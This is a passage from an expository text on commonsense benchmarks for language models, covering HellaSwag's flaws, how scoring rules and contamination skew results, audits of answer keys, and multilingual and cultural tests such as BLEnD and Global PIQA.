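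Zellers and colleagues had expected this and planned to build the next version with the newest models as generator and filter. Developers mostly kept using the old version. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, included it in the first version of its Open LLM Leaderboard, which thousands of people used to choose models.

Four other multiple-choice tests from 2019 and 2020 often appear beside it. The examples below are invented.

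| Test | What it asks | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Which of two things fits a gap in a sentence | 2 | The cake didn't fit in the tin because the ___ was too small. (cake, tin) |
| Social IQA | Why people act as they do, how they feel, what they do next | 3 | Ana lent Ben her car. How does Ben feel? (grateful, bored, insulted) |
| Physical IQA (PIQA) | Which of two ways to reach a practical goal works | 2 | To dry wet shoes, stuff them with (newspaper, ice). |
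| CommonsenseQA | General questions that workers wrote around links in ConceptNet | 5 | Where does milk stay cold? (fridge, oven, drawer, car, attic) |

Of the five tests, HellaSwag is the closest to scripts, since many of its questions ask for the next step in a familiar activity.

### What a list of options does

A test-taker who has to finish a story about a restaurant must think of paying, but one who is given four options only has to see that paying fits better than the other three, or find something wrong with each of those. Because recognizing an answer is easier than producing one, a multiple-choice score is weak evidence of whether the test-taker would have thought of the answer unprompted. This matters for scripts in particular because people mostly use them without prompting.

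The wrong options determine how hard it is to recognize the right one. In another experiment, Zellers and colleagues filtered the WikiHow endings with a smaller version of BERT, and the full-sized BERT then scored 63 percent. When the full-sized BERT did the filtering, its accuracy was near 40 percent. The articles, right answers and tested model were the same in both cases. A model's score on a filtered test therefore depends on both its knowledge and how it compares with the model used as the filter.

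Options also leak information, as those of SWAG and Cosmos QA did. Contamination raises scores in a different way. If a model has memorized the answers to a fraction $c$ of the questions and would get a fraction $a$ of the others right, its score is

$$c + (1 - c)\,a.$$

A model with a true accuracy of 80 percent that has memorized 30 percent of the questions scores 86 percent. Training data can inflate HellaSwag scores in two ways. HellaSwag's test answers are private, but its validation questions are public with their answers, and many developers test on those instead. The right endings in the WikiHow part are also passages from public web pages, so a model trained on the original article may recognize the real ending even if HellaSwag was not in its training data.

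### One item, three answers

Developers score a language model on multiple-choice questions in two main ways. One is to show it the question with numbered options and have it reply with a number. This works for models trained to follow instructions, but small or untuned models often fail to reply in the right form. The other is log-likelihood scoring, in which the model never sees the options together. The developer adds each option to the question separately and compares the probabilities the model gives to the resulting texts. There are several ways to compare these probabilities, and they can lead to different answers.

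A question might ask a model to continue "The diner had finished her meal and wanted to go home. First she" with "ordered", "settled the check" or "looked at the menu". The probabilities are invented, and each short word counts as one token.

| Option | Probability of each token | Total probability | Average log-probability per token | Probability after a neutral text about restaurants | Total ÷ neutral |
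|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordered | 0.02 | **0.0200** | −3.91 | 0.0400 | 0.5 |
| settled the check | 0.01, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.0030 | −1.94 | 0.0002 | **15** |
| looked at the menu | 0.02, 0.7, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.0022 | **−1.53** | 0.0056 | 0.4 |

Scored by total probability, the model chooses "ordered" because a single common word is more likely than a whole phrase. Averaging over tokens, the usual correction for length, selects "looked at the menu" because its later words are easy to predict once the phrase has begun. Only the last column gives the right answer. It shows how much more likely each option becomes after this text than after a neutral one, and "settled the check" becomes 15 times more likely. The model and its knowledge are the same in all three cases.

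The right answer can also do badly on total probability because the model gives some of that probability to other wordings of the same answer. Most people would write that she paid. If the model gives "paid" a probability of 0.30, it has the right idea, but "paid" isn't an option, and its probability doesn't count toward "settled the check". *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named the problem after the different wordings, or surface forms, that compete for a fixed amount of probability. In its example, from CommonsenseQA, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model gives a higher probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option.

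Their remedy is the last column of the table. For an option $y$, a question $x$ and a short neutral text $d$ from the same domain, the score is

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid d)}.$$

The logarithm of this ratio is a form of pointwise mutual information, which Chambers and Jurafsky used in 2008 to keep common verbs from ranking first for every gap. Holtzman and colleagues compared the rules on the largest GPT-3, without worked examples in the prompt. They also tried a rule that ignores the question and picks the option with the highest probability after the neutral text.

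| Test (options) | Question ignored | Total probability | Average per token | Total ÷ neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (2) | 56.0% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| Story Cloze Test (2) | 51.9% | 79.3% | 83.1% | 84.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (5) | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| HellaSwag (4) | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

COPA is a small test about cause and effect. Dividing by the neutral probability works best on the first three tests, but on HellaSwag it is the worst of the three serious rules, and the choice of rule there changes the score by almost 24 points. Holtzman and colleagues explain that HellaSwag's wrong endings are often strange in themselves, so a rule that discounts how likely each ending is in general removes the clue that gives the answer away. GPT-3 got 43.5 percent on HellaSwag without using the question, which fits this explanation.

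It is less certain that competition between wordings is the main cause of the differences. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by reversing the COPA questions, scoring "the bar closed" after "it was 3 AM, so" instead of "it was 3 AM" after "the bar closed because". The scored text is then the same for every option, so wordings cannot compete. In one example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" made the original answer about 55 times less probable but hardly affected the reversed version. Across the whole test, though, reversing the questions improved total-probability scoring by at most four points, on the largest GPT-2, and lowered the score of the largest GPT-3 from 85.2 to 83.6 percent. Holtzman and colleagues think the reversed sentences are less natural, which may partly explain these results.

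*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a test for when competition cannot change a model's choice. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, only 0.15 is left for all other texts. Even if all of that went to synonyms of the weaker option, its total would be 0.45, still below 0.55. In the restaurant item, nearly all the probability is on texts outside the list of options, so competition could easily change the choice.

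Asking for an option number avoids the competition, because the model compares the options directly, but it can change how models rank. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) scored two 32-billion-parameter models both ways on HellaSwag. Qwen 2.5 got 92 percent with option numbers and 84 percent with average log-likelihood, while OLMo 2 got 86 and 87 percent, so Qwen led by the first method and OLMo by the second. Scores from option numbers can also be unstable. Chizhov and colleagues cite findings that OLMo's score on HellaSwag ranged from 1 to 99 percent depending on the instructions, and that reordering the options in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, lowered most models' scores by around 10 percent.

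### HellaSwag without its questions

Chizhov and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet examine all 10,042 validation questions in HellaSwag and told it which answer to each was labeled correct.

| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| At least one wrong option is nonsense | 84.5% |
| The question text is ungrammatical | 39.7% |
| At least one wrong option is ungrammatical | 39.4% |
| Another option is as good as the marked one | 21.1% |
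| The right option is ungrammatical | 6.1% |
| No option makes sense | 4.1% |
| The marked answer is wrong | 3.7% |

Some of these figures look worse than they are. HellaSwag was designed to have wrong endings that people would find ridiculous, so the 84.5 percent partly reflects that design. Nearly four in five of the ungrammatical question texts come from video captions, which deliberately stop mid-sentence. The 21.1 percent figure is the least reliable. For a later version of the paper, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of Claude, two people also checked 100 questions. They agreed on the best option 86 percent of the time, but hardly ever on which other options were just as good, and neither agreed with Gemini about that. Chizhov and colleagues then dropped that category from their analysis.

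Ungrammatical wrong options are over six times as common as ungrammatical right ones, so a model can often do well by avoiding options with bad grammar.

To see how much this helps, Chizhov and colleagues removed the question text and gave models only the endings and any opening words of the sentence. The table gives results scored by average log-likelihood.

| Model | Accuracy with question | Accuracy without question | Same choice both times |
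|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 45% | 37% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 62% | 47% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 84% | 62% | 71% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 87% | 65% | 74% |

Removing the question text left a model's choice unchanged on 68 percent of the questions, on average. Replacing the question with "Lorem ipsum" filler text gave similar results. With no question text, all ten models compared got the same 18 percent of the questions right.

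Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the question text is not decisive in about 68 percent of cases, and that HellaSwag should not be used to test commonsense in its current state. The 68 percent overstates the problem a little. Qwen's figure is 71 percent, but 60 of those 71 points come from items it answered correctly both with and without the question, and an unchanged correct answer does not show that the question had no effect. Accuracy with and without the question is better evidence. After correction for guessing, the two larger models keep a little over three fifths of their score without the question, about as much as the networks tested on MCScript kept without the story.

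Contamination could produce the same pattern, since a model that has memorized the right ending can pick it without the question. Chizhov and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because models also kept choosing the same wrong answers. Their argument is good for small models such as Pythia, which made the same wrong choice on 39 percent of the questions and the same right choice on 32 percent. It is weak for large models such as OLMo 2, which made the same wrong choice on only 9 percent and the same right choice on 64 percent.

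Length is another clue. Averaging scores over tokens favored longer endings, as it did in the restaurant item. Llama 3.2 got 72 percent of items right when the correct ending was the longest and 59 percent when a wrong ending was the longest.

Chizhov and colleagues then built GoldenSwag, a repaired version of HellaSwag. They removed questions with nonsensical or ungrammatical text, though they allowed nonsense in the wrong options. They also removed questions with a disputed answer, questions whose options differed too much in length, and questions that at least seven of ten models could answer without the question text. This left 1,525 questions, 15.2 percent of the original. The small models did worse on these than on HellaSwag and the large models did better, which suggests that bad questions had been lowering the large models' scores. The small models also fell below chance when they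 saw only the endings, but this isn't strong evidence that the repair worked, because the filter had removed the questions that these models could answer that way.

### Does a high score predict anything else?

A flawed test can still be useful. If models that score well on HellaSwag also do well on other tasks that need everyday knowledge, a developer can choose models by their scores without knowing exactly what the test measures. The strength of this relationship is the test's criterion validity. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, August 2026) measured criterion validity for four tests and examined whether repairing a test improves it.

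Gevers and Daelemans tested 23 models whose weights anyone can download, from six families: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. They ran each model on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA, and on a repaired version of each. GoldenSwag and a filtered Social IQA leave out bad questions, while WinoWhat and Physical IQA-RUP reword the originals. Three control tests measured general ability: BLiMP (grammar), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and parts of MMLU-Redux (mathematics and logic). They also tested the models on eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, which they call downstream tasks. They scored everything by average log-likelihood. On four downstream tasks with recurring labels, they also subtracted each label's log-probability after an empty prompt, much as Holtzman and colleagues had proposed.

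To compare two tests, they ranked the models on each and computed the Spearman correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks (the formula assumes no ties). Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and opposite ones −1.

Repairing the tests mostly didn't change how they ranked models, except that WinoWhat ranked them differently from WinoGrande and the other tests. The original tests correlated with each other at about 0.92 on average and the repaired ones at about 0.75, and WinoWhat caused most of the drop. No repaired test was reliably better than its original at predicting the downstream tasks. The clearest difference favored the original WinoGrande, which correlated at 0.88 with a task about false beliefs, while WinoWhat correlated at only 0.35. Cleaner questions may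 still be worth having, but on this evidence, switching to the repaired tests won't help developers choose models better.

Scores on the tests predicted performance on few downstream tasks. Most of the strong positive correlations were with two tasks, False Beliefs and TRIP, and some were with a sarcasm task. On a task about what speakers imply, several correlations were negative, meaning that models with higher commonsense scores tended to do worse.

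A good all-round model does well on most tests, so even a high correlation between two tests may have nothing to do with commonsense. Gevers and Daelemans first addressed this by recomputing the correlations after removing the influence of model size, family and control scores. None of them was then statistically significant, although the one between HellaSwag and TRIP was still large. With only 23 models, this method could easily miss a real effect.

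Their other method was closer to what a developer wants to know. They trained a simple statistical model on five families and had it predict the downstream scores of the sixth, then repeated this for each family. They compared predictions from model size and control scores alone with predictions that also used commonsense scores. The measure was

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

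where $y_i$ is a model's real score, $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted one and $\bar{y}$ the average over all models. Perfect predictions give 1. Zero means the predictions are no better than giving every model the average score, and a negative value means they are worse. The table shows the best result with commonsense scores included, for accuracy and for macro-F1, which is the F-score averaged over the possible answers so that rare answers count as much as common ones.

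| Downstream task | What it requires | Questions | $R^2$, accuracy | $R^2$, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | Tracking what a character believes | 192 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TRIP | Tracking physical changes in a story | 100 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Presupposition | Seeing what a sentence takes for granted | 201 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Implicature | Seeing what a speaker suggests without saying it | 121 | No gain | Positive |
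| Indirect Requests | Recognizing a request phrased as something else | 64 | No gain | Positive |
| TimeDial | Judging times and durations in a conversation | 60 | Positive | Not meaningful |
| SARC7 | Classifying sarcasm | 100 | Negative | Negative |
| CEI | Judging what a speaker feels | 31 | Negative | Negative |

The commonsense scores raised $R^2$ for accuracy from −0.28 to 0.48 on False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 on TRIP, and these gains held for families not used to fit the statistical model. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that the two tasks may be predictable because, like the tests, they involve choosing the option that is consistent with a described state of affairs.

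The tests' names were a poor guide to what they predicted. If Social IQA measured social knowledge and Physical IQA measured physical knowledge, each should best predict tasks of its own kind. Overall, though, tests correlated less with tasks of their own kind than with tasks of other kinds.

Choosing a model for a downstream task by its commonsense score would also have worked badly. A model's rank on a commonsense test differed from its rank on a downstream task by about six places on average, compared with 7.7 places if 23 models were shuffled at random. The top three on the test and the top three on the task typically had about one model in common.

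The failures deserve less weight than the successes because some of the downstream tasks are tiny. On the 31 questions of CEI, a model with a true accuracy of 50 percent could easily score from 32 to 68 percent. Rankings from so few questions are mostly noise, so no test could predict them well. The models are also old, dating from 2022 to 2024, and none has more than 72 billion parameters. They range from weak to fairly strong, which makes them easy to rank. The strongest current models would all score near the top of HellaSwag, so their small differences would probably predict even less.

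There are still good reasons to use multiple choice. Running all 23 models on all 19 sets of questions cost Gevers and Daelemans $65. Log-likelihood scoring involves no randomness and no human judges, whose ratings of written answers vary, so anyone with the same model and questions can repeat the result. It also works on small models, and on large ones partway through training, before they can follow instructions. Developers can use it to compare two versions of the same model, and the comparison is fair enough to be useful because the scoring rule is fixed and the flaws in the questions affect both versions.

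These advantages hold only if everybody uses the same rule, and researchers often publish scores without naming theirs. Naming the rule and adding the model's score without the question text would take little extra work, only a second run on shorter texts.

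## Questions with more than one acceptable answer, 2020 to 2026

Most tests of everyday knowledge accept only one answer per question, though everyday questions often have several. If a test asks what people do before they leave for work, some will think of a shower and others of breakfast, and both answers are acceptable. The answers usually form a distribution, with a few common ones, many rarer ones and some that hardly anybody would give. Even for a restaurant visit, Bower and colleagues' students agreed widely on only a few steps.

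A multiple-choice question can work with a single marked answer if the distractors are clearly worse. When researchers make the distractors harder, as they did for HellaSwag with adversarial filtering, some of the "wrong" answers also make sense. Since 2020, researchers have tried scoring answers against what many people say, and have measured how often people disagree with the existing answer keys.

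### A hundred answers to each question

*ProtoQA* (Boratko, Li and colleagues, 2020) takes its format from the American game show Family Feud, in which contestants guess the most common answers from a poll of 100 people. Boratko and colleagues collected 9,762 of the show's questions from fan websites as training data. For testing, they altered existing questions to make new ones, so that no model could have seen them. For example, a question about what people in a rush might forget to wear became "Name something that people usually do before they leave the house for work".

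For each new question, the researchers collected answers from 100 workers in the United States, and two experts grouped the answers by meaning. For the question about leaving for work, 43 answers involved showering or cleaning and 30 involved breakfast. The rest fell into smaller groups, such as locking the door or grabbing the keys, saying goodbye, and praying. They dropped any question whose eight largest groups held fewer than 85 of the 100 answers, so the test leaves out the questions on which people agree least. That left 154 questions, 102 of them for the final test.

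A model has to produce its own answers, ranked from most to least common. Each answer that matches a group earns as many points as the group has members, but each group counts only once, so "have a bath" earns nothing after "take a shower". Some rules limit the number of answers, and others let the model continue until it has given a set number of wrong ones. The score is the share of available points that the model earns under the rule used.

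Suppose the third-largest group, about keys and doors, has 10 members (an invented figure), and all 100 answers belong to some group. Suppose also that a model answers "eat breakfast", "take a shower" and "feed the cat", and that "feed the cat" matches no group.

| Rule | Points earned | Points available | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 30 | 43 | 70% |
| First two answers | 73 | 73 | 100% |
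| First three answers | 73 | 83 | 88% |
| Until the first wrong answer | 73 | 100 | 73% |

The model loses points in the first row for putting breakfast ahead of showering, although both are good answers. A multiple-choice item with "shower" marked as correct and "breakfast" as a distractor would give it no points.

Boratko and colleagues tested GPT-2 as released, GPT-2 fine-tuned on the game show's questions, and a system that used BERT to find answers in Reddit posts. For the human baseline, they collected answers from 30 more people per question and ranked the answers by how many people gave each. The table gives scores that allow an answer to match a group through WordNet synonyms.

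| Test-taker | First answer only | First three | First ten | Until the third wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT searching Reddit | 3.4% | 6.4% | 15.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-2 | 6.2% | 18.5% | 30.5% | 17.9% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 36.4% | 44.4% | 53.5% | 41.7% |
| People | 78.4% | 76.8% | 77.0% | 74.0% |

The human row reports the results of a poll of 30 people and overstates how well any one of them would do. On the question about leaving for work, one person answering like the original 100 respondents would earn, on average, about two thirds of the available points with a first answer, because most people would not say "shower".

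Open-ended questions avoid the clues that come with answer options, but their scores also depend on how the program matches answers to groups. Compared with human judgments, WordNet matching almost never accepted a wrong answer, but it recognized only 58 percent of the answers it should have. Matching by the similarity of RoBERTa's internal representations recognized 66 percent, but about a quarter of its matches were wrong. With that method, the score for BERT's first answer rose from 3.4 to 49.1 percent, while people's rose only from 78.4 to 81.2. Boratko and colleagues recommended WordNet as the safer choice.

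Reporting bias may explain some of GPT-2's mistakes. When asked for things around the house that people often replace, humans most often answered light bulbs and toilet paper, while the fine-tuned model most often answered dishes, the toilet, the kitchen and furniture. Boratko and colleagues thought the model failed where people rarely discuss the best answer, and people seldom write about changing a light bulb. Models have improved greatly since GPT-2, so the gap between its scores and human scores doesn't show how current models compare.

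### Auditing the answer keys

Few tests followed ProtoQA in collecting 100 answers per question, so researchers went back to existing multiple-choice tests and checked their answer keys against new human judgments. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues drew 125 questions each from Social IQA and CommonsenseQA. People saw one option at a time and rated its plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Each of the 1,000 options got five ratings, and nobody rated more than one option for the same question.

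In one item, Ash retakes a failed test and redeems themselves, and the question is how Ash will feel. The ratings averaged 4.8 for "proud", 4.2 for "relieved" and 3.6 for "accomplished", but "proud" is not the marked answer. The highest-rated option differed from the marked answer on 28 of the 125 questions in each dataset, or 22.4 percent. The researchers inspected these questions and found that most were ambiguous or had options that did not fit the question's meaning. They found far fewer such problems in an equal number of the other questions.

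The 22.4 percent probably overstates the share of bad keys, because an average of five ratings is noisy and raters disagreed a good deal, especially about social situations. When Palta and colleagues had people choose the best answer with all the options in view, the majority agreed with the key on more than 87 percent of the questions in each dataset. By that measure about one key in eight is in doubt, which is still enough to lower scores noticeably.

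| Test-taker | Social IQA, mismatched questions | Social IQA, other questions | CommonsenseQA, mismatched questions | CommonsenseQA, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority vote) | 71.2% | 94.4% | 70.4% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4 | 53.8% | 89.9% | 59.3% | 92.0% |
| Average of nine models | 53.8% | 84.1% | 63.4% | 82.8% |

Part of the drop comes from the selection itself, since Palta and colleagues chose the mismatched questions because people's ratings contradicted the answer key. But these questions still lowered GPT-4's scores by about eight points on each test, to 81.7 percent on Social IQA and 84.3 percent on CommonsenseQA. Nearly half of the 18 points GPT-4 lost on Social IQA therefore do not reflect missing social knowledge.

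Questions with more than one acceptable answer seem to be more common in tests of everyday knowledge than in academic ones. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to flag questions for human review when their wording or options seemed unclear. The model flagged 18.4 percent of the questions in CommonsenseQA and 2.8 percent of those in MMLU. Developers can delete the bad questions, as in GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, but Gevers and Daelemans found that such repairs mostly leave the ranking of models unchanged.

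### How much a gap between two scores means

Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, measured disagreement on a larger scale. They borrowed their method from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, which defines noise as variation in judgments that should be identical. On Mechanical Turk, 244 workers judged whether 2,000 short sentences from a test called ComVE, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple", were plausible, with five workers judging each sentence. Kejriwal and colleagues then ran ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each level of agreement and scored it against both the workers' majority and ComVE's original key.

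| Agreement among the five workers | Sentences | Share | ChatGPT, scored by the majority | ChatGPT, scored by the original key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 1,249 | 62% | 95% | 95% |
| Four against one | 497 | 25% | 90% | 86% |
| Three against two | 254 | 13% | 70% | 76% |

Counting the votes shows how far an ordinary person would get on this test. The workers sided with the majority in

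$$\frac{1249 \times 5 + 497 \times 4 + 254 \times 3}{10{,}000} \approx 90\%$$

of their judgments. A model with exactly the judgment of a typical worker would therefore score about 90 percent. A model that scores 95 is better at predicting the majority than most individuals are, which need not mean that it knows more about milk and apples. Disagreement on ComVE's real task is probably lower, since there the test-taker compares two sentences and picks the more plausible one.

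If the samples are representative, about two thirds of ChatGPT's errors, measured against the majority answer, fall on the 38 percent of sentences where at least one worker dissented. Switching keys changed its accuracy on those sentences by four to six points, up for some kinds of sentence and down for others. Weighted by how common each kind is, its overall score is 90.6 percent with one key and 90.4 percent with the other. So a noisy key can make individual answers unreliable and still give a stable overall score.

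Kejriwal and colleagues warned that a gap of 3 to 5 percent between two systems does not necessarily mean that one is better. They based this on a second test, TG-CSR, with questions about four situations, including a camping trip and a dental cleaning. Six annotators answered everything, and the researchers scored each one against the most common answer of the other five. Accuracy was usually above 85 percent, with a margin of error of 3 to 5 points either way. The warning is sound, but this margin is mostly a matter of the number of questions. For an accuracy $a$ on $n$ questions, the 95 percent margin is

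$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}},$$

which for 90 percent on 300 questions is 3.4 points, even if the key is perfect.

On a 300-question test with ComVE's proportions, 38 questions would be disputed three-to-two sentences. If two models agreed on everything else and each guessed at random on those 38, the gap between their scores would stay within about 3 points 95 percent of the time. On all 2,000 sentences, it would stay within about 1 point. A longer test reduces this random gap, but not the advantage of a model that consistently reads ambiguous questions the way the people who wrote the answer key did, for instance because it trained on other questions they wrote. Leading models are often only a point or two apart on these tests, and either effect could easily produce a gap of that size.

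### How common is common sense?

Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, defined common sense as whatever people believe and expect others to believe. Unlike an audit, this definition does not require the majority to be right. They had 2,046 people on Mechanical Turk rate 4,407 statements. Each person saw 50 and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

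Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, set out the calculation for a single statement. If a share $d$ of raters agree with it, the consensus is

$$c = 2\,|d - 0.5|,$$

which is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. A statement that everybody rejects also gets 1, since people then share the belief that it is false. The awareness $a$ is the share of raters who correctly predicted what the majority would say. The statement's "commonsensicality" is $m = \sqrt{c \times a}$, so a statement needs both to score well. Of 22 people who rated "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed and 21 expected most others to agree. This gives $c = 0.73$, $a = 0.95$ and $m = 0.83$. For "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 of 21 people agreed, so its consensus is only 0.14.

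People are scored in a similar way. A person's consensus is the share of statements on which they side with the majority, their awareness is the share on which they predict the majority correctly, and the two are combined by the same square root. According to CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, an article by Whiting and Watts's own research group, what people considered common sense varied little with race or political leaning. Nguyen and colleagues report that people who are better at reading others' emotions tend to score higher. CSSLab's *How "Common" is Common Sense?* shows that people overestimate others' agreement with statements about religion but estimate it almost perfectly for technical topics.

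To find out how much common sense a whole population shares, Whiting and Watts looked for groups of people who all agree on the same set of claims. They called the result "pq common sense", where $p$ is the share of people in the group and $q$ is the share of claims they all agree on. Suppose Ann believes claims 1, 2 and 3, Ben believes 1, 2 and 4, and Cem believes 1, 3 and 4. All three share one of the four claims, so $p$ is 100 percent and $q$ is 25 percent. Any two share two claims, so $p$ is 67 percent and $q$ is 50 percent. In the real data, most such groups contained either few people or few claims, so Whiting and Watts concluded that little common sense is shared by everyone.

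That conclusion needs some caution because each person rated about 1 percent of the statements, and a statistical model predicted the other 99 percent before the search for groups began. The choice of statements also matters. Nearly a third came from books of aphorisms or political campaign emails, and few people would expect everyone to agree with those. Facts scored 9.4 points higher than opinions on average, and statements about the physical world scored higher than statements about social life. The corpus contains some script knowledge, such as "The last thing you do when you take a shower is dry off", but not enough to show how widely people share scripts.

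Nguyen and colleagues then put the same two questions to 35 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They treated each model as a survey respondent, and 25 of the 35 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3 percent and beat 64.5 percent of the people. Flan-T5-XXL, a small model by current standards, scored 80.4 percent, almost the same as GPT-4's 80.6. Claude 3 Opus beat only about a third of the people. People have an advantage in this comparison because their own votes help decide the majority, but the results held when the researchers corrected for this.

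These rankings are hard to interpret as rankings of knowledge. The score had no significant correlation with how often users prefer a model in side-by-side comparisons. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the statement about showing up but correctly predicted that most people would agree. It lost points for disagreeing, as did the nine people who disagreed. A model's prediction of the majority view is better evidence that it knows what people take for granted than its own agreement is, but the combined score gives the prediction only half the weight.

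The researchers also used each model to imitate a whole population, treating a 0.9 probability of "yes" as 90 percent of people agreeing. They scored every statement for this imaginary population and correlated the scores with the human ones. The best models reached 0.43 and GPT-4o reached 0.13, while two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. Each half had only about a dozen ratings per statement, so a model that gave the true shares should score above 0.60. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, probably because their developers had trained them to give one preferred answer. Such a model can identify the most common answer and still estimate poorly how many people would give it.

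### Dinner times and school snacks

All the human raters in these studies were in the United States or answered in English, but scripts vary by country. Weddings have different steps, people greet each other with different gestures, and even routine meals differ in their hours and food. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on this kind of knowledge. The contest used an extended version of BLEnD, a 2024 dataset with questions on food, sport, work, family, education and holidays. Examples include when people in a region typically have dinner and what the most common snack for school children is.

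The contest covered more than 30 pairs of a language and a place. For 17 pairs added in 2026, the organizers recruited at least five local people per pair. Each had spent at least half their life in the place and answered without language models or search engines. In the short-answer track, a system had to write an answer, in the local language or in English, that matched one of the local answers. In the multiple-choice track, the questions were in English, the four options reflected habits in different countries, and the option with the most local votes was correct. An hour that was correct for Spain could be a wrong option for Sweden, so a model could reject few options as absurd.

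Sixty-two teams submitted final entries. The organizers report results mainly for the new pairs, because some systems had perfect or near-perfect scores on parts of the 2024 data, which suggested contamination. GUIR won the multiple-choice part with an average of 94.8 percent, using a chain of reasoning, voting and debate between copies of a model. GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt got 92.7 percent. On short answers, the top team and GPT-4.1 both averaged 59.5 percent, although the team used the newer GPT-5.2 and looked up passages about the region.

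| Place | GPT-4.1, short answers in the local language | GPT-4.1, short answers in English | GPT-4.1, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 78.6% | 67.4% | 97.4% |
| Japan | 66.4% | 54.0% | 89.0% |
| Egypt | 64.6% | 58.2% | 94.3% |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0% | 60.0% | 91.1% |
| Morocco | 31.2% | 43.4% | 84.9% |

The same model scores far lower when it has to write the answer, but some of that gap comes from the scoring. The organizers accepted only exact matches after standardizing word forms. They avoided looser matching because similar answers can still be wrong, such as "cake" for a place where people eat croissants for breakfast. When GUIR had people check its Persian answers, its score was 18 points higher than the official one. Exact matching probably also lowers scores in Moroccan Arabic, which has no standard spelling. For Ireland and Morocco, GPT-4.1 did much better in English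 than in the local language, so some of the regional gap must come from the language and the scoring rather than from gaps in its knowledge of local habits. Even in English, though, it did worse on Morocco than on any other place in the table.

*Global PIQA* (2025) covers more languages with fewer questions. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote or checked questions modeled on Physical IQA, in 141 language varieties. One part has 100 two-option questions in each of 136 varieties, written directly in that variety. About 60 percent of these involve local food, customs or other culturally specific matters. The other has 103 four-option questions, which two English speakers wrote to depend on culture as little as possible and which were then translated into 131 varieties.

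A 2026 revision reports that some closed models, from a group including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, averaged over 90 percent on both parts. The best model with public weights, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, averaged 84.9 percent on the locally written questions and 82.4 percent on the translated ones. On the translated questions, it scored 88.1 percent in European languages and 60.5 percent in those of Sub-Saharan Africa. Even the best closed model had a 68-point gap between its best and worst languages. The table gives the best score by any model in some of the hardest languages, corrected for guessing because the two parts have different numbers of answer options.

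| Language | Translated questions | Corrected | Locally written questions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% | 11% | 65% | 30% |
| Idoma | 37% | 16% | 75% | 50% |
| Isoko | 60% | 47% | 96% | 92% |
| Lingala | 92% | 89% | 72% | 44% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 93% | 76% | 52% |

A low score on the translated questions in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, cannot come from a lack of knowledge about how objects behave, since the same models answer the same questions well in other languages. They evidently cannot read Ekpeye well enough. In Lingala and Plateau Malagasy, the models can read the language but still miss questions about local matters, which is better evidence of a gap in cultural knowledge. The evidence for any one language is weak, because a score of 72 percent on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points, and contributors in different countries wrote questions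 of different difficulty. Isoko shows the opposite pattern from Lingala, so culture is not the only difference between the translated questions and the local ones.

### Is some everyday knowledge universal?

In every country, cups break when they fall and cooking a meal comes before eating it. If most everyday knowledge is like this, a single answer key may be good enough for much of it. The translated half of Global PIQA is a reasonable test of that idea. Native speakers of 131 language varieties checked whether each question and its answer were still valid, and only six of the original 109 questions had to be removed for all varieties. Some of the six were already ambiguous in English, and others failed because of vocabulary rather than facts. One question, about whether sugar melts or dissolves, was removed because at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. Two more were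 removed from the Ekpeye version because the language has no terms for north, south, east and west.

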